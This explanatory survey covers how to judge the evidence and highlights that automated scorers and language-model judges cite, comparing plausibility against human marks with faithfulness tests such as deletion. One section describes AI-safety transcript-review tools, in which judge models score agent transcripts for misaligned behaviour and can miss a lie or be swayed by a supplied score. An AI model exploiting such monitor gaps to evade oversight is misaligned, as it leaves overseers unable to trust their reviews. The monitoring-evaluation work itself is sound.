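The order of steps in a prompt's instructions doesn't always match the order of the output. *BoRP* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models, includes a prompt with instructions to formulate a rationale and then assign a score based on it, but the required format is one line with the score first and the rationale second. Unless the model reasons before writing that line, it has to produce the score before writing any rationale.

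A model's score can change a lot depending on whether it writes its reasons before or after the score. Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, asked four OpenAI models to rate 25 sets of dialogues from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). One version of GPT-4 gave an average score of 5.34 when it wrote its reasons first and 3.26 when it wrote the score first, although the reasons were similar. When it wrote only a score, the average was 3.13. So asking for reasons after the score hardly changed the score, as we would expect if the model wrote the reasons to fit a score it had already given.

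A later version of GPT-4 gave about the same ratings in either order, 7.54 and 7.69. The experiment also had no human ratings, so it doesn't show which order is more accurate. These models are now old, and many current ones reason at length before writing the visible response. Such a model may choose a score while reasoning and then write the evidence first because the format requires it.

The prompt in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* requires the observed evidence first, then a rationale that connects it to the rubric, then the score. The evidence should also include the absence of a feature if that matters. For a response near a boundary, the rationale has to explain why the neighbouring score fits less well. This would be useful for the osmosis answer, because explaining why it received 4 rather than 3 would require justifying the consequence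 point.

The researchers tested versions of this prompt on 500 student narratives from each of grades 6, 7 and 8, using an open-weight OpenAI model. The best version, which included scored examples, reached a QWK of 0.81, 0.85 and 0.89 in the three grades. An ordinary prompt with examples reached 0.70, 0.69 and 0.71. However, the best version also contained a fuller description of the task and an analysis of each example, so the improvement may not be due to the order of the fields at all.

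In the same experiment, asking the model to reason before scoring lowered agreement. An ordinary prompt without examples had a QWK of about 0.63, compared with 0.50 to 0.55 for one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Adding reasoning steps to the new prompt also lowered agreement in every grade. The researchers suggest that explicit reasoning may be less useful when the model has no clear standard of evidence to reason towards.

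### When the model already has a score

*When Rubrics Change* (2026), a paper on scoring critical thinking in essays, includes a prompt that gives a language model the correct score before asking it to explain why the essay merits that score. The paper also describes scorers trained to output both a score and a justification.

This can be a sensible way to explain scores that people have already verified, but the prompt gives the model no reason to question the score. If a developer supplied the osmosis answer with a score of 4, the model would have to find a consequence in it, and S4 would be an obvious candidate. The quote would pass the string check and look like independent support for the score.

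In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) tested how a supplied score affects the score a language model gives and its reasons. They used 98 health research papers from a British university's internal assessment. Two to four specialists had reviewed each paper, and the researchers rounded the average of their scores to a reference score from 1 to 4. Language models then reviewed the papers with and without a score in the prompt.

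When Preiss and Yang supplied each of the four possible scores in turn, the final score matched the supplied one in 32% of cases, so the models weren't simply copying. A model that ignored the supplied score and always gave a paper the same rating would match in 25%. But the supplied and final scores had a correlation of 0.32, so the supplied score had some influence. Supplying the specialists' score improved accuracy in all seven settings reported. For the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, exact agreement rose from 64% to 84%.

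When the score changed, the reasons given for it often changed too. In the main text analysis, which used a much smaller Llama model, 68 reviews had originally scored a paper too low. Giving the model the specialists' score corrected 31 of them, and these reviews shifted clearly towards describing strengths rather than weaknesses. The shift was much smaller in the reviews whose scores remained too low. For papers originally scored too high, the corrected reviews mentioned novelty and world-leading work less.

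Preiss and Yang grouped the reviews by whether the score had changed, so the comparison can't establish whether the new reasons led to the new score or followed from it. But the only deliberate change to the prompt was a number, and the reasons in the model's output often differed for the same paper. If a system uses a language model to double-check human marking and includes the human mark in the prompt, the model's quotes are therefore not independent evidence that the mark is right.

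The models were also much better at finding strengths than weaknesses. Another language model compared their reviews with the specialists' reports, counting each partial match as half. The reviews covered 76 to 79% of the strengths that specialists had mentioned for papers scored too low, but only 20 to 24% of the weaknesses they had mentioned for papers scored too high. A reviewer would therefore have found few reasons in the model's account to lower a generous score. The study tested older models in a single field of research, and Preiss and Yang note that experts still need to validate the automatic comparison.

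### Colour from a second model

The passages on the screen may not come from the scorer. *AERA Chat* (Li, Bobrov and colleagues, 2024) presents a marking interface in which a teacher enters a question, its rubric, the key elements of a correct answer and a batch of student answers. Several language models score each answer, and their results appear side by side on cards, each with the score at the top and a written rationale below.

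The teacher can then switch on two kinds of highlighting. One marks the key elements in the student's answer, and the other marks the reasons in the rationale for awarding and deducting points. For both, the system sends a separate request to GPT-4o to label individual words. Li and colleagues describe the highlighting as "an independent semantic comparison tool", so it doesn't record what the scorer used.

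This independence could help a reviewer notice a scoring error. Suppose a teacher lists the key elements of the osmosis answer as the process, an example and a consequence. A good labeller would colour S1 and S3 and find no consequence, so the reviewer would see that an answer with a missing element had received full marks. But if the labeller mistook S4 for a consequence and coloured it, the colour would seem to confirm the scorer's error. The reviewer would not learn why the scorer awarded the point in either case.

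A small evaluation suggests that a model that scores more accurately doesn't always give better rationales. On four science and biology questions, the researchers' own fine-tuned model reached a QWK of 0.73 to 0.82, while GPT-4o, prompted without examples, reached 0.01 to 0.36. Annotators then checked the rationales for 20 student answers, rejecting any that contained a mistake, and accepted 40% of each model's rationales. With only 20 answers, these percentages are very rough, but they give a school that chose the fine-tuned model for its scores no evidence that its rationales are more reliable.

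### Linking findings to messages in AI transcripts

AI developers use similar methods to review transcripts of AI systems at work, which can be far longer than an essay. A language model reads the transcript, gives a score or label, and cites numbered messages that a human can open.

Anthropic launched one such tool, Petri, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. An "auditor" model puts the model under test through simulated situations, and a "judge" model scores the transcripts for misaligned behaviour. According to Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*, part of the tool's documentation, the judge scores each dimension from 1 to 10, and for most dimensions a higher score is worse. The judge also writes a summary, a justification for each score above 1, and a list of highlights, all citing messages by number.

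Some of Petri's highlights are evidence for the scores, and others mark turning points or other interesting moments so that a reader can follow the audit without opening the full transcript.

A score of 1 comes without a justification, so if the judge overlooks a lie in message 40 and gives a 1, the reviewer has no reference to check and no sign of the error. Meridian Labs advises users who doubt a score to follow the references in its justification, which can reveal messages the judge misread but not ones it missed. The documentation also recommends checking first whether the audit worked, because the judge may accurately cite behaviour from a situation that was too implausible to mean much.

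UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, and Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout, which can analyse thousands of transcripts in parallel. The default prompt in Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* instructs the model to give an explanation that cites message numbers, then the answer on the last line. Reviewers can click a number in Meridian Labs' viewer to open the message.

Two details of the setup affect what the evidence can show. By default, Inspect Scout removes system messages, which contain the operator's standing instructions to the AI, so the model reviewing the transcript may correctly cite a refusal without having the instruction that called for it. Developers can also unintentionally put the answer before the evidence. In one of the documentation's examples of a structured answer, the category comes before the reason, so a model that fills in the fields in order will classify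 the problem before explaining it.

Docent, a tool from the AI research organisation Transluce, by default has a language model judge write an explanation with citations before choosing "match" or "no match". The interface turns the citations into links. Transluce's *Manage Rubrics* no longer recommends writing the judge's rubrics by hand. Instead, a plugin generates an analysis plan that includes steps where a language model evaluates the transcripts.

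These links save reviewers a lot of searching, but a working link proves only that the cited message exists. A message can contain pages of computer output, so citing its number may narrow the search much less than quoting from an essay does.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has several models review the same transcript. Each returns its scores with a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the relevant message numbers. In its published results, CAISI counted a detection if the average confidence was at least 5. If one model cites message 12 with a confidence of 9 and another cites message 40 with a confidence of 3, the average is 6 and the detection counts, even though the models relied on different evidence and one reported low confidence. The reviewer models also receive the original grading system's score, which may help them understand what happened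 but could also influence their judgement, as the supplied scores did in Preiss and Yang's experiment.

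## Agreement with passages that people mark

Researchers often evaluate highlights by comparing them with passages that people have marked as the reasons for a score. A closer match makes a highlight more plausible. This comparison is convenient because it requires no access to the scorer, and developers can use the same marked answers to test many highlighting methods. But it can't show whether a passage affected the automated score.

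### Measuring the overlap

Suppose a person marks S1, S2 and S3 in the osmosis answer. *Precision* is the share of the system's highlight that the person also marked, and *recall* is the share of the person's marks that the highlight covers. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Intersection over union (IOU), also called the Jaccard coefficient, divides what both marked by what either marked. Counting whole sentences gives these results:

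| Highlight | Precision | Recall | F1 | IOU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 and S3 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| S3 and S4 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| S4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All four sentences | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Highlighting S1 and S3 agrees well with the person's marks, but a reviewer who checks only those sentences will confirm the wrong score. Highlighting S3 and S4 exposes the shortcut but agrees half as well. Highlighting S4 alone would lead the reviewer directly to the mistake, but its agreement is 0. The person marked what earns points, but the scorer gave a point for something that earns none, so a highlight that reveals the error has to differ from the person's marks.

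Highlighting the entire answer gives the highest F1 here, but it doesn't show a reviewer which sentences support the score. Even choosing two sentences at random gives an average F1 of 0.6, because people marked most of this answer. An F1 of 0.8 therefore means little unless we know how much text the system highlighted and what F1 a random highlight of the same length would get.

F1 and IOU put these highlights in the same order, since F1 = 2 × IOU ÷ (1 + IOU), but F1 is higher for any partial overlap. Counting words instead of sentences also changes the results, and the first two F1 values become 0.84 and 0.42. Boundaries can make a bigger difference. If one person marks all 15 words of S3 and another marks only "water passing from the soil into the root hairs", their IOU is 9/15, or 0.6. If the second person marks only "root hairs", it falls to 0.13, although both people have found the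 same example. Some researchers therefore count two spans as a match if their IOU exceeds a threshold such as 0.5, or if they share at least one character.

*The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) lists one more common measure, the area under the precision-recall curve. It suits attributions because it uses the ranking of all the passages and needs no cut-off. For the osmosis answer, the leave-one-out values (0, 0, 1 and 1) have an area of 0.67. The Shapley values, which are all 1 and so don't rank any sentence above another, have an area of 0.75.

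None of these measures works for written reasons. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) instead uses cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of two texts. This can match reasons that are worded differently, but "S4 states a consequence" and "S4 doesn't state a consequence" would probably also come out as similar, even though they justify different scores.

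### How much people agree with each other

A system is unlikely to match people's marks better than people match each other's. People agree very well when the criteria are narrow. In *Japanese-English Sentence Translation Exercises Dataset for Automatic Grading* (Miura, Funayama and colleagues, 2024), professional graders graded 3,498 translations of 21 Japanese sentences. For each criterion, they gave a score and marked the phrase that justified it. A second grader then marked 20 responses to each of ten questions. The F-score for agreement between graders on the phrases was 0.92.

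Agreement on the scores was a kappa of 0.74. Kappa corrects for chance, so this doesn't show that the graders agreed more about the phrases than about the scores. The task also gives graders little choice about what to mark. For one criterion, they check whether the student used the past tense "saw" in a sentence about seeing a koala, so there is usually only one phrase to mark.

When criteria are this narrow, a mismatch between the marked passages can show where the model went wrong. One student wrote "before I have seen it". The graders gave 0 for tense and marked "seen". GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, gave full marks and cited "I had never", from another part of the sentence. A reviewer could tell from that phrase alone that the model had checked the wrong verb.

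Agreement tends to be lower when people choose passages from longer texts. Törnqvist and colleagues asked two graduates in data mining and computer science to label exam answers as satisfactory or not, and to select the phrases and sentences that justified each label. In a trial with 20 answers, the F1 for these justifications was 0.81, where two selections matched if their intersection over union was above 0.5. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.43 between people who marked errors in machine translations, based on the characters they both marked.

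Some of this disagreement is harmless. *RIGOURATE* (2026), a paper on exaggerated claims in science, used several language models to select evidence from research papers. The models usually selected the same core evidence but included different amounts of context, and some claims had several valid supporting passages. Exam graders can differ in the same way. One grader might mark S1 and S3 in the osmosis answer, and another S2 and S3. Both would be right and give 3 points, but the F1 between their selections would be 0.5.

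Agreement also depends on the subject. *LIME-LLM* (2026) reports Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, for passages that justify labels. Agreement was higher for sentiment, where words like "excellent" make the label clear, than for hate speech, where annotators may focus on different parts of the context. However, the annotators in the sentiment task checked passages that a language model had proposed, which probably makes agreement easier than starting from an unmarked text.

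### Scorers compared with graders

*Do Deep Neural Nets Display Human-like Attention in Short Answer Scoring?* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct comparison for short answers. The researchers recruited 20 graders at Monash University in Australia, all with at least a master's degree and some teaching experience. The graders scored 60 answers to three questions from ASAP-SAS, with five answers at each score from 0 to 3 per question. Ten people graded each answer, for a total of 600 gradings. After a practice round, each grader read the question, the rubric and sample answers, scored an answer, and then marked the words that had raised or lowered its quality.

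The scorers were fine-tuned BERT models, one per question, with a QWK of 0.83 to 0.89. To find each model's important words, Zeng and colleagues selected those that received the most attention, excluding stopwords. They used a regression fitted to the graders' own marks to decide how many words to select for an answer of a given length.

The words the models selected had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.252 with the graders' words, compared with 0.149 for words chosen at random. These figures correspond to F1 values of very roughly 0.40 and 0.26, so the models' selections were better than chance but still quite different from the graders'. The overlap between two graders would make the comparison more useful, because a random baseline doesn't show how much of the gap comes from BERT and how much from differences in how people mark words.

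Overlap was higher for words that raised an answer's quality (0.251) than for words that lowered it (0.174). The graders also found merits easier to mark than faults. They marked at least one merit in 75% of gradings, but at least one fault in only 43%. Some faults are omissions, so there is no passage to mark.

Overlap was also almost unrelated to whether the scores were right. It was 0.254 when the grader and the model both matched the original human scores or both failed to, and 0.248 when only one of them matched. Close agreement between a highlight and a grader's marks is therefore very weak evidence that the score can be trusted. The grader and the model may both rely on words about the topic but weight them differently.

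These results concern attention, which is an unreliable guide to what moved a score. Törnqvist and colleagues compared people's marks with attributions from SHAP and integrated gradients instead. Their annotators marked 200 answers to five data-mining questions, and the researchers counted a match whenever the IOU between the system's sentences and the annotator's passages exceeded a threshold:

| IOU threshold | Matches with SHAP | Matches with integrated gradients |
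|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92% | 91% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 45% |

The two methods get nearly the same results, although they can divide up a score quite differently. Törnqvist and colleagues also report F1 values of 0.63 and 0.62 at the 0.5 threshold, but these add no information. Every answer should produce a match, so precision is always 1 and F1 can be calculated directly from the 46% and 45%.

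The evaluation had no random baseline, and the lower thresholds may be easy to reach by chance. The justifications for satisfactory answers averaged 55 words, and answers in the full collection averaged 155. If a person marks 55 words of a 155-word answer, 55 words chosen at random from the same answer would have an IOU of about 0.2 with the person's selection.

### Evidence for a level that is already known

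In the CLPsych 2024 task, a competition for research teams working on language and mental health, teams received posts by 125 users of a Reddit forum, along with the suicide risk level that experts had already given each user. The teams had to highlight the phrases that supported that level (Chim, Tsakalidis and colleagues, 2024, *Overview of the CLPsych 2024 Shared Task*).

Two graduate students in clinical psychology, who also knew the risk level, marked the reference passages. A senior clinician supervised their training, and the students discussed disagreements and revised their marks until they agreed on the most important phrases. On 13 items that both students marked, their F1 was 0.96 under a relaxed rule that accepts partial matches. The sample is small, and because the students trained together on the same guidelines, the score doesn't measure how well two clinicians would agree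 independently.

The main measure was recall. For each passage the students had marked, the organisers found the passage in the team's highlights that was closest in meaning, then averaged the similarity scores. Because teams could raise this score by highlighting more, a second version reduced recall in proportion when a team's highlights for a user were longer than the students' marks, so that highlights twice as long halved it.

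| Team | Recall | Recall adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| SophiaADS | 0.944 | 0.489 |
| UZH_CLyp | 0.910 | 0.742 |
| MHNLP | 0.910 | 0.197 |
| SCALAR-NITK | 0.886 | 0.784 |

SophiaADS had the best recall of the 15 teams, but the adjustment cut it by nearly half. SCALAR-NITK came 12th on recall but had the highest adjusted figure of the submissions in the results table. UZH_CLyp and MHNLP had the same recall, but a clinician using MHNLP's highlights would have far more text to read. The adjusted figure is therefore more useful for a reviewer with limited time.

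These results don't show whether a system can detect risk, because the teams started with the correct risk level. A system that does well might find equally convincing support for an incorrect level.

The 2025 competition paired marked passages with a score for the writer's well-being. *Who We Are, Where We Are* (2026) describes an entry that predicted the score with a regression and found the evidence with separate classifiers. Both parts could agree well with the annotators even if the evidence had no influence on the score.

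### Results for newer language models

The best recent evidence comes from translation. Annotators mark the errors in a translation, so the marked spans play a similar role to passages that lower an essay score. Almaghout and colleagues gave four language models instructions adapted from those for human annotators and compared their marks with people's. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. The table shows F1 on two public collections:

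| Collection | What counts as overlap | Two people | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Shared characters | 0.43 | 0.16 to 0.18 |
| 2025 | Any shared character in the span | 0.45 | 0.30 to 0.31 |
| 2023 | Shared characters | 0.43 | 0.27 to 0.39 |
| 2023 | Any shared character in the span | 0.51 | 0.39 to 0.44 |

The models did better on the 2023 collection, but the two collections use different marking schemes, and the older one may have been in the models' training data. On the 2025 collection, the models did much better when any overlap with a human-marked passage counted as a match. This suggests that they often found roughly the right place but marked more or less text than people did.

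Agreement on the scores was more mixed. Almaghout and colleagues compared Gemini with human annotators in 44 combinations of language pair and subject area. In eight, Gemini's scores agreed with the annotators' scores significantly better than the annotators' scores agreed with each other. In 20, they agreed significantly worse, and in the other 16 there was no significant difference. So a model can match people's scores about as well as another person would and still mark different errors.

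One of the failures involved translations into Egyptian Arabic, about 60% of which were in Modern Standard Arabic. People gave these a 0, as the instructions required, while the models gave them high scores because the translations were accurate. The entire text is in the wrong variety of Arabic, so no single phrase is the error.

In at least 80% of cases, the character positions that the models gave for their spans also didn't match the quoted text, so the researchers searched for that text instead. This supports asking a scorer for a sentence number and an exact quote, as many developers already do.

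These four models are weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, and the researchers turned off or limited reasoning for three of them, so newer models may do better. Low overlap also doesn't necessarily mean bad marking, because a model can mark a real error that a person missed, which lowers its F1 score. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested language models on finding translation errors, propaganda techniques and faults in texts generated from data. The models agreed only moderately with skilled human annotators, but made errors at a similar rate to skilled crowdworkers.

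Reports that models agree with people better than people agree with each other also need careful reading. *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?* (2025) found this for some models. It pairs the spans from each side to give the highest total F1, compares each model with two annotators separately, and keeps the higher result. If one person marks S1 and S3 and another marks S2 and S3, their F1 with each other is 0.5. A model that marks S1 and S3 gets 1.0 against the first person and 0.5 against the second, so its reported result is 1.0. Taking the higher value is reasonable when several passages are equally valid, but the result isn't comparable with the 0.5 between the two people, because the model had two chances to match and they had only one.

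### Whether people's marks show how they scored

All of these comparisons treat people's marks as the standard. But the graders in the study by Zeng and colleagues scored each answer before marking any words, and the students in the CLPsych task received the risk level first. The text they marked may therefore justify the judgment without being what led to it.

Psychologists have long doubted that people can report the causes of their own judgments. People may have no direct access to the processes that shaped a judgment, and they can give convincing reasons for a choice even when an experimenter has secretly manipulated its outcome. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) reviews this evidence and argues that convincing reasons from language models deserve the same caution.

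This matters more if developers use the marks as a record of how experts score than if the marks only have to show what earns a point. In the second case, another person can check whether S3 gives an example of osmosis, however the first grader arrived at the score. The graders' scores also need to be right, but in the Monash study only 57% matched either of the two original human scores for the answer.

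To test how human graders' evidence relates to their scores, Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026), in *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, collected 400 gradings from ten tutors, covering 100 narrative essays. The tutors graded each essay on ten criteria, for a total of up to 40 points, and linked passages to the criteria as evidence. The numbers of passages cited under each criterion explained only 16% of the variance in total scores.

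That is weak evidence against the passages, because the number of passages doesn't reflect what they contain. One tutor cited four passages about an essay's characters and gave a third of the available points, but cited only one passage about another essay's theme and gave full points. The four passages may each have shown a fault that lowered the score.

Talsania and colleagues put more weight on another finding. They reconstruct each score from the criteria and the evidence, and conclude that removing a criterion changes the result substantially while removing passages barely changes it. They infer that the passages may mostly be justifications that tutors added afterwards. The value of each criterion in this reconstruction is

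value = (1 ÷ number of passages) × Σ (points awarded ÷ maximum points)

The sum has one term for each passage, but the terms are all identical, since the points belong to the criterion and not to the passage. The formula adds up several copies of one number and then divides by the number of copies. If a tutor gives the osmosis answer 2 out of 2 for the process and cites S1 and S2, the possible results are:

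| Passages cited for the process | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| S1 and S2 | (1 + 1) ÷ 2 | 1 |
| S2 only | 1 ÷ 1 | 1 |
| S4 only | 1 ÷ 1 | 1 |
| None | Set to 0 by definition | 0 |

Removing S1 or replacing both passages with an irrelevant one can't change the value. Only removing the last passage has an effect, and then the criterion adds nothing to the total. Removing a criterion also deletes its entire contribution. The contrast that Talsania and colleagues describe therefore follows largely from their formula, and would appear even if every tutor had based the score entirely on the cited passages. They give detailed figures for removing criteria but none for removing passages. They also acknowledge that their analysis concerns the structure of explanations rather than the causes of grading decisions.

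A real test would delete cited and uncited passages from the essays and have other tutors grade what remains.

The study is more convincing on how much tutors differ. They fell into two groups based on the kind of evidence they cited. One group cited an average of 1.68 passages per essay for accuracy, while the other cited 0.68 and spread its attention more evenly over features of the story such as description and theme. The same highlight of a grammatical mistake could therefore count as plausible when compared with one group's marks and implausible when compared with the other's.

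## Testing whether the marked passages drive the score

People's marks can't show whether a passage affected an automated score, so researchers change the text and score it again. They usually measure two things. *Comprehensiveness* is the fall in the score when they remove the highlighted spans, and a larger fall is better. *Sufficiency* is the fall in the score when they keep only the highlighted spans, and a smaller fall is better. If R is the set of highlighted sentences, then

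comprehensiveness = f(N) − f(N without R)

sufficiency = f(N) − f(R)

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined both measures for a benchmark of seven text collections in which people had marked the reasons for each label. For the osmosis answer, which scores 4, they give these results:

| Highlight | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score with nothing else | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
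| S1 and S3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| S3 and S4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| S1, S3 and S4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| All four sentences | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The highlight of S1 and S3 has the better sufficiency, because together they earn 3 of the 4 points. The highlight of S3 and S4 has the better comprehensiveness, because nothing else in the answer can replace them, whereas S2 can replace S1. A developer who chose between the highlights by sufficiency would leave the shortcut in S4 unmarked. Comprehensiveness can also miss evidence. If the student had written two strings of technical terms and the scorer needed only one, removing either one would not lower the score.

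Highlighting the whole answer gives the best possible result on both measures, so comparisons are fair only between highlights of similar length. To compare attributions, DeYoung and colleagues mark the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results, calling this average the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

They also measure the fall in the probability of the model's original output rather than the fall in points. As with ContextCite, a passage that lowered the score can therefore count as evidence for that score. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses the logarithm of the probability, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 counts the same as a fall from 0.02 to 0.01. Published figures for "comprehensiveness" may therefore refer to quite different quantities.

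### Comparison with random deletions

Removing almost any text can change a score, so a result needs a baseline. In the osmosis answer, two sentences chosen at random average 1.33 on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The pair S1 and S3 is therefore worse than chance on comprehensiveness but better on sufficiency, and the pair S3 and S4 is the reverse.

DeYoung and colleagues report such baselines, and some attributions barely beat them. On a fact-checking dataset, attention had a comprehensiveness of 0.037, compared with 0.034 for random words, and both had a sufficiency of 0.122. LIME did much better, with a comprehensiveness of 0.212 and a sufficiency of 0.014. On film reviews, random words had a sufficiency of 0.330, so 0.122 would have been a good score there.

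A random baseline does not make different scorers comparable. If a scorer gave all 4 points to any answer containing S4, removing S3 and S4 would lower the score by 4 points instead of 2, but the highlight would not be twice as faithful. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) raises this problem for models that rely on different numbers of features, since a model that uses few features changes its output after fewer deletions. It proposes estimating the lowest and highest values each model could reach and judging a result against those limits.

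### Texts unlike anything the scorer has seen

A common objection to deletion tests is that the shortened texts are unfamiliar to the model. If a model does worse on a text with missing words, researchers can't easily tell whether the cause is the lost information or the unfamiliar input. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) credits Hooker and colleagues with the most concrete version of this argument.

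Hase and colleagues reply that, for a single trained model, there is no doubt that replacing the words changed the output. A different model, trained on shortened texts, might have reacted differently.

They think a better objection is that a model has learned nothing from data about how to treat inputs unlike its training texts, so its output for such inputs depends partly on chance factors such as its random starting weights. Readers expect a highlight to reflect what the model learned, and would be surprised to hear that a different random seed could have changed the highlight.

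Their solution is to train the model on each text twice, once complete and once with 50 to 95% of the words hidden, using the same label both times. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six collections, and the models coped much better with missing words. The measurements changed a lot. For example, on yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the comprehensiveness of LIME's highlights fell from 52 to 36 points on a 100-point scale.

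This solution doesn't carry over directly to scoring. A positive film review is still positive with half its words hidden, but an osmosis answer without S3 no longer contains an example. A scorer trained to give the shortened answer the original score would learn to award points for missing content. Developers would need people to score the shortened answers, which is expensive.

The objection is also weaker when the shortened text still looks natural. A student could easily have written the osmosis answer without S3. Ten sentences kept from a lesson transcript are unlike anything in the training data, so sufficiency is usually the less trustworthy measure for long texts. Deleting random passages of the same length as the highlight also helps test the objection. If those deletions barely change the score, the strangeness of the shortened text alone probably doesn't explain the effect of removing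 the highlight.

Another criticism is that these tests may favor methods that resemble them. Hase and colleagues tried random highlights, kept the best one, and beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons with the same amount of computation. This is less surprising because the search chooses highlights by the same measure used to evaluate them. *Normalized AOPC* describes a more general form of the criticism, that these measures are themselves a kind of attribution and may reward similar methods instead of faithful ones.

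### More plausible without being more faithful

In *根拠箇所に基づく自動採点結果の説明*, Sato, Funayama and colleagues (2022) measured plausibility and faithfulness on the same exam answers. They used 33 criteria from the Japanese short-answer collection described earlier, each with 200 training answers, and trained ten neural scorers per criterion to average out random variation. They compared highlights from attention and from several gradient methods.

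They measured plausibility by calculating F1 against the justification cues that people had marked. They measured faithfulness with comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the deletion rate. The deletion rate is the share of words they had to mask, starting with the highest-ranked, before the predicted score changed, and a lower rate is better.

They also varied the training. Some scorers learned only from scores, while others also learned to match either their attention weights or their integrated gradients to the human cues.

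| Trained on | Highlight from | F1 with human cues | Deletion rate | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | Attention | 0.48 | 23% | 0.31 |
| Scores only | Integrated gradients | 0.46 | 20% | 0.31 |
| Scores, with attention matched to cues | Attention | 0.79 | 23% | 0.33 |
| Scores, with attention matched to cues | Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 17% | 0.37 |
| Scores, with gradients matched to cues | Attention | 0.55 | 16% | 0.37 |
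| Scores, with gradients matched to cues | Integrated gradients | 0.75 | 14% | 0.38 |

Random words had an F1 of 0.36, a deletion rate of 53 to 60% and a comprehensiveness of about 0.1, so every method in the table reveals something about the scorer.

The third row matters most to anyone buying a scoring product. Training attention on human cues made the highlights far more convincing, but the deletion rate stayed at 23% and comprehensiveness hardly improved. A customer who compared the highlights with a teacher's marks would see a large improvement, even though the highlights were little or no better at showing what the score depended on.

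In one answer, the attention highlight agreed closely with the human cue, but Sato and colleagues had to mask 47% of the words, starting with those given the most attention, before the predicted score changed. Integrated gradients ranked words around the cue highly, and masking the top 12% of words in that ranking was enough to change the score. The scorer may therefore have learned to use words that often appear near the right content. The attention highlight would have reassured a reviewer, even though the integrated gradients result would have given a developer a reason to investigate.

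The last row is more encouraging because training the gradients improved both F1 and the deletion rate. The deletion rate for random words also fell, from 59% to 53%, so some of that improvement may come from the scorer's output changing more easily. Still, highlights can be both plausible and faithful if training makes the scorer itself rely on the right passages.

### SHAP against a language model's choices

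The largest comparison for rubric-based scoring uses lesson transcripts. Bueno and colleagues took 6,005 segments, each about 15 minutes long, from recorded mathematics lessons in American elementary schools, and used 4,775 for training and 1,230 for testing. An expert had rated the teacher's feedback in each segment from 1 to 7.

Eight of the 17 scorers were fine-tuned encoders, such as BERT and RoBERTa, and SHAP estimated how much each sentence contributed to their scores. The other nine were prompted open-weight language models with between 4 and 235 billion parameters. Each of these models scored the segment and was asked in a separate prompt to identify the ten most influential sentences by number.

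The two methods selected very different evidence. The mean overlap (intersection over union) between their sets of ten sentences was 0.085, or one or two shared sentences. Both selected mostly the teacher's sentences, but a random selection would too, since teachers spoke 70% of the sentences.

For each scorer, Bueno and colleagues then deleted the ten sentences chosen by its own method, one at a time, and scored the transcript again after each deletion. For six of the scorers, they also deleted random sentences of matching length and sentences chosen by the other method. The table shows the average fall in the score after ten deletions. A negative number means the score rose.

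| Scorer | Own method's sentences | Random sentences | Other method's sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | 0.329 (SHAP) | 0.082 | 0.019 to 0.022 |
| ALBERT base | 0.219 (SHAP) | 0.075 | 0.005 to 0.010 |
| DeBERTa V3 large | 0.049 (SHAP) | −0.064 | 0.003 to 0.007 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.388 (its own ranking) | −0.036 | 1.280 to 1.435 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.174 (its own ranking) | −0.076 | −0.567 to 0.133 |
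| Mistral Small | 0.033 (its own ranking) | 0.016 | −0.163 to 0.049 |

The paper's main claim is that SHAP gives more faithful explanations than language models do. The evidence for this is strong for the encoders. Deleting the sentences SHAP picked changed BERT large's score by a third of a point, while deleting those the language models picked changed it by about 0.02, less than random deletions did. A developer who fine-tunes an encoder and then asks a language model to highlight the evidence for its scores should expect the highlights to have almost no connection to those scores.

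SHAP's win in this comparison is unsurprising, because SHAP varies the input to BERT and records how its score changes, which is close to what the deletion test does. The language models had no access to BERT. Their prompt also described the score as an expert's annotation, although it was a scorer's prediction, and asked which sentences had most influenced it. A model that followed this prompt would choose sentences that justify the score under the rubric. Those sentences could be good evidence for a teacher even if they had not influenced BERT.

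The case is much weaker for language models that score transcripts themselves. Bueno and colleagues never calculated SHAP values for these scorers. When each method chose sentences for its own scorers, the results for SHAP (0.049 to 0.329, median 0.20) overlapped heavily with those for the language models' rankings (0.033 to 0.388, median 0.17). The models were again asked about an expert's score, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model would do if asked what had influenced its own score.

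SHAP put its sentences in a better order. BERT large's score fell most after the first deletion (0.080) and least after the tenth (0.014), as it should if the ranking is right. For Qwen3 235B, the score fell less after the first deletion (0.031) than after the tenth (0.141).

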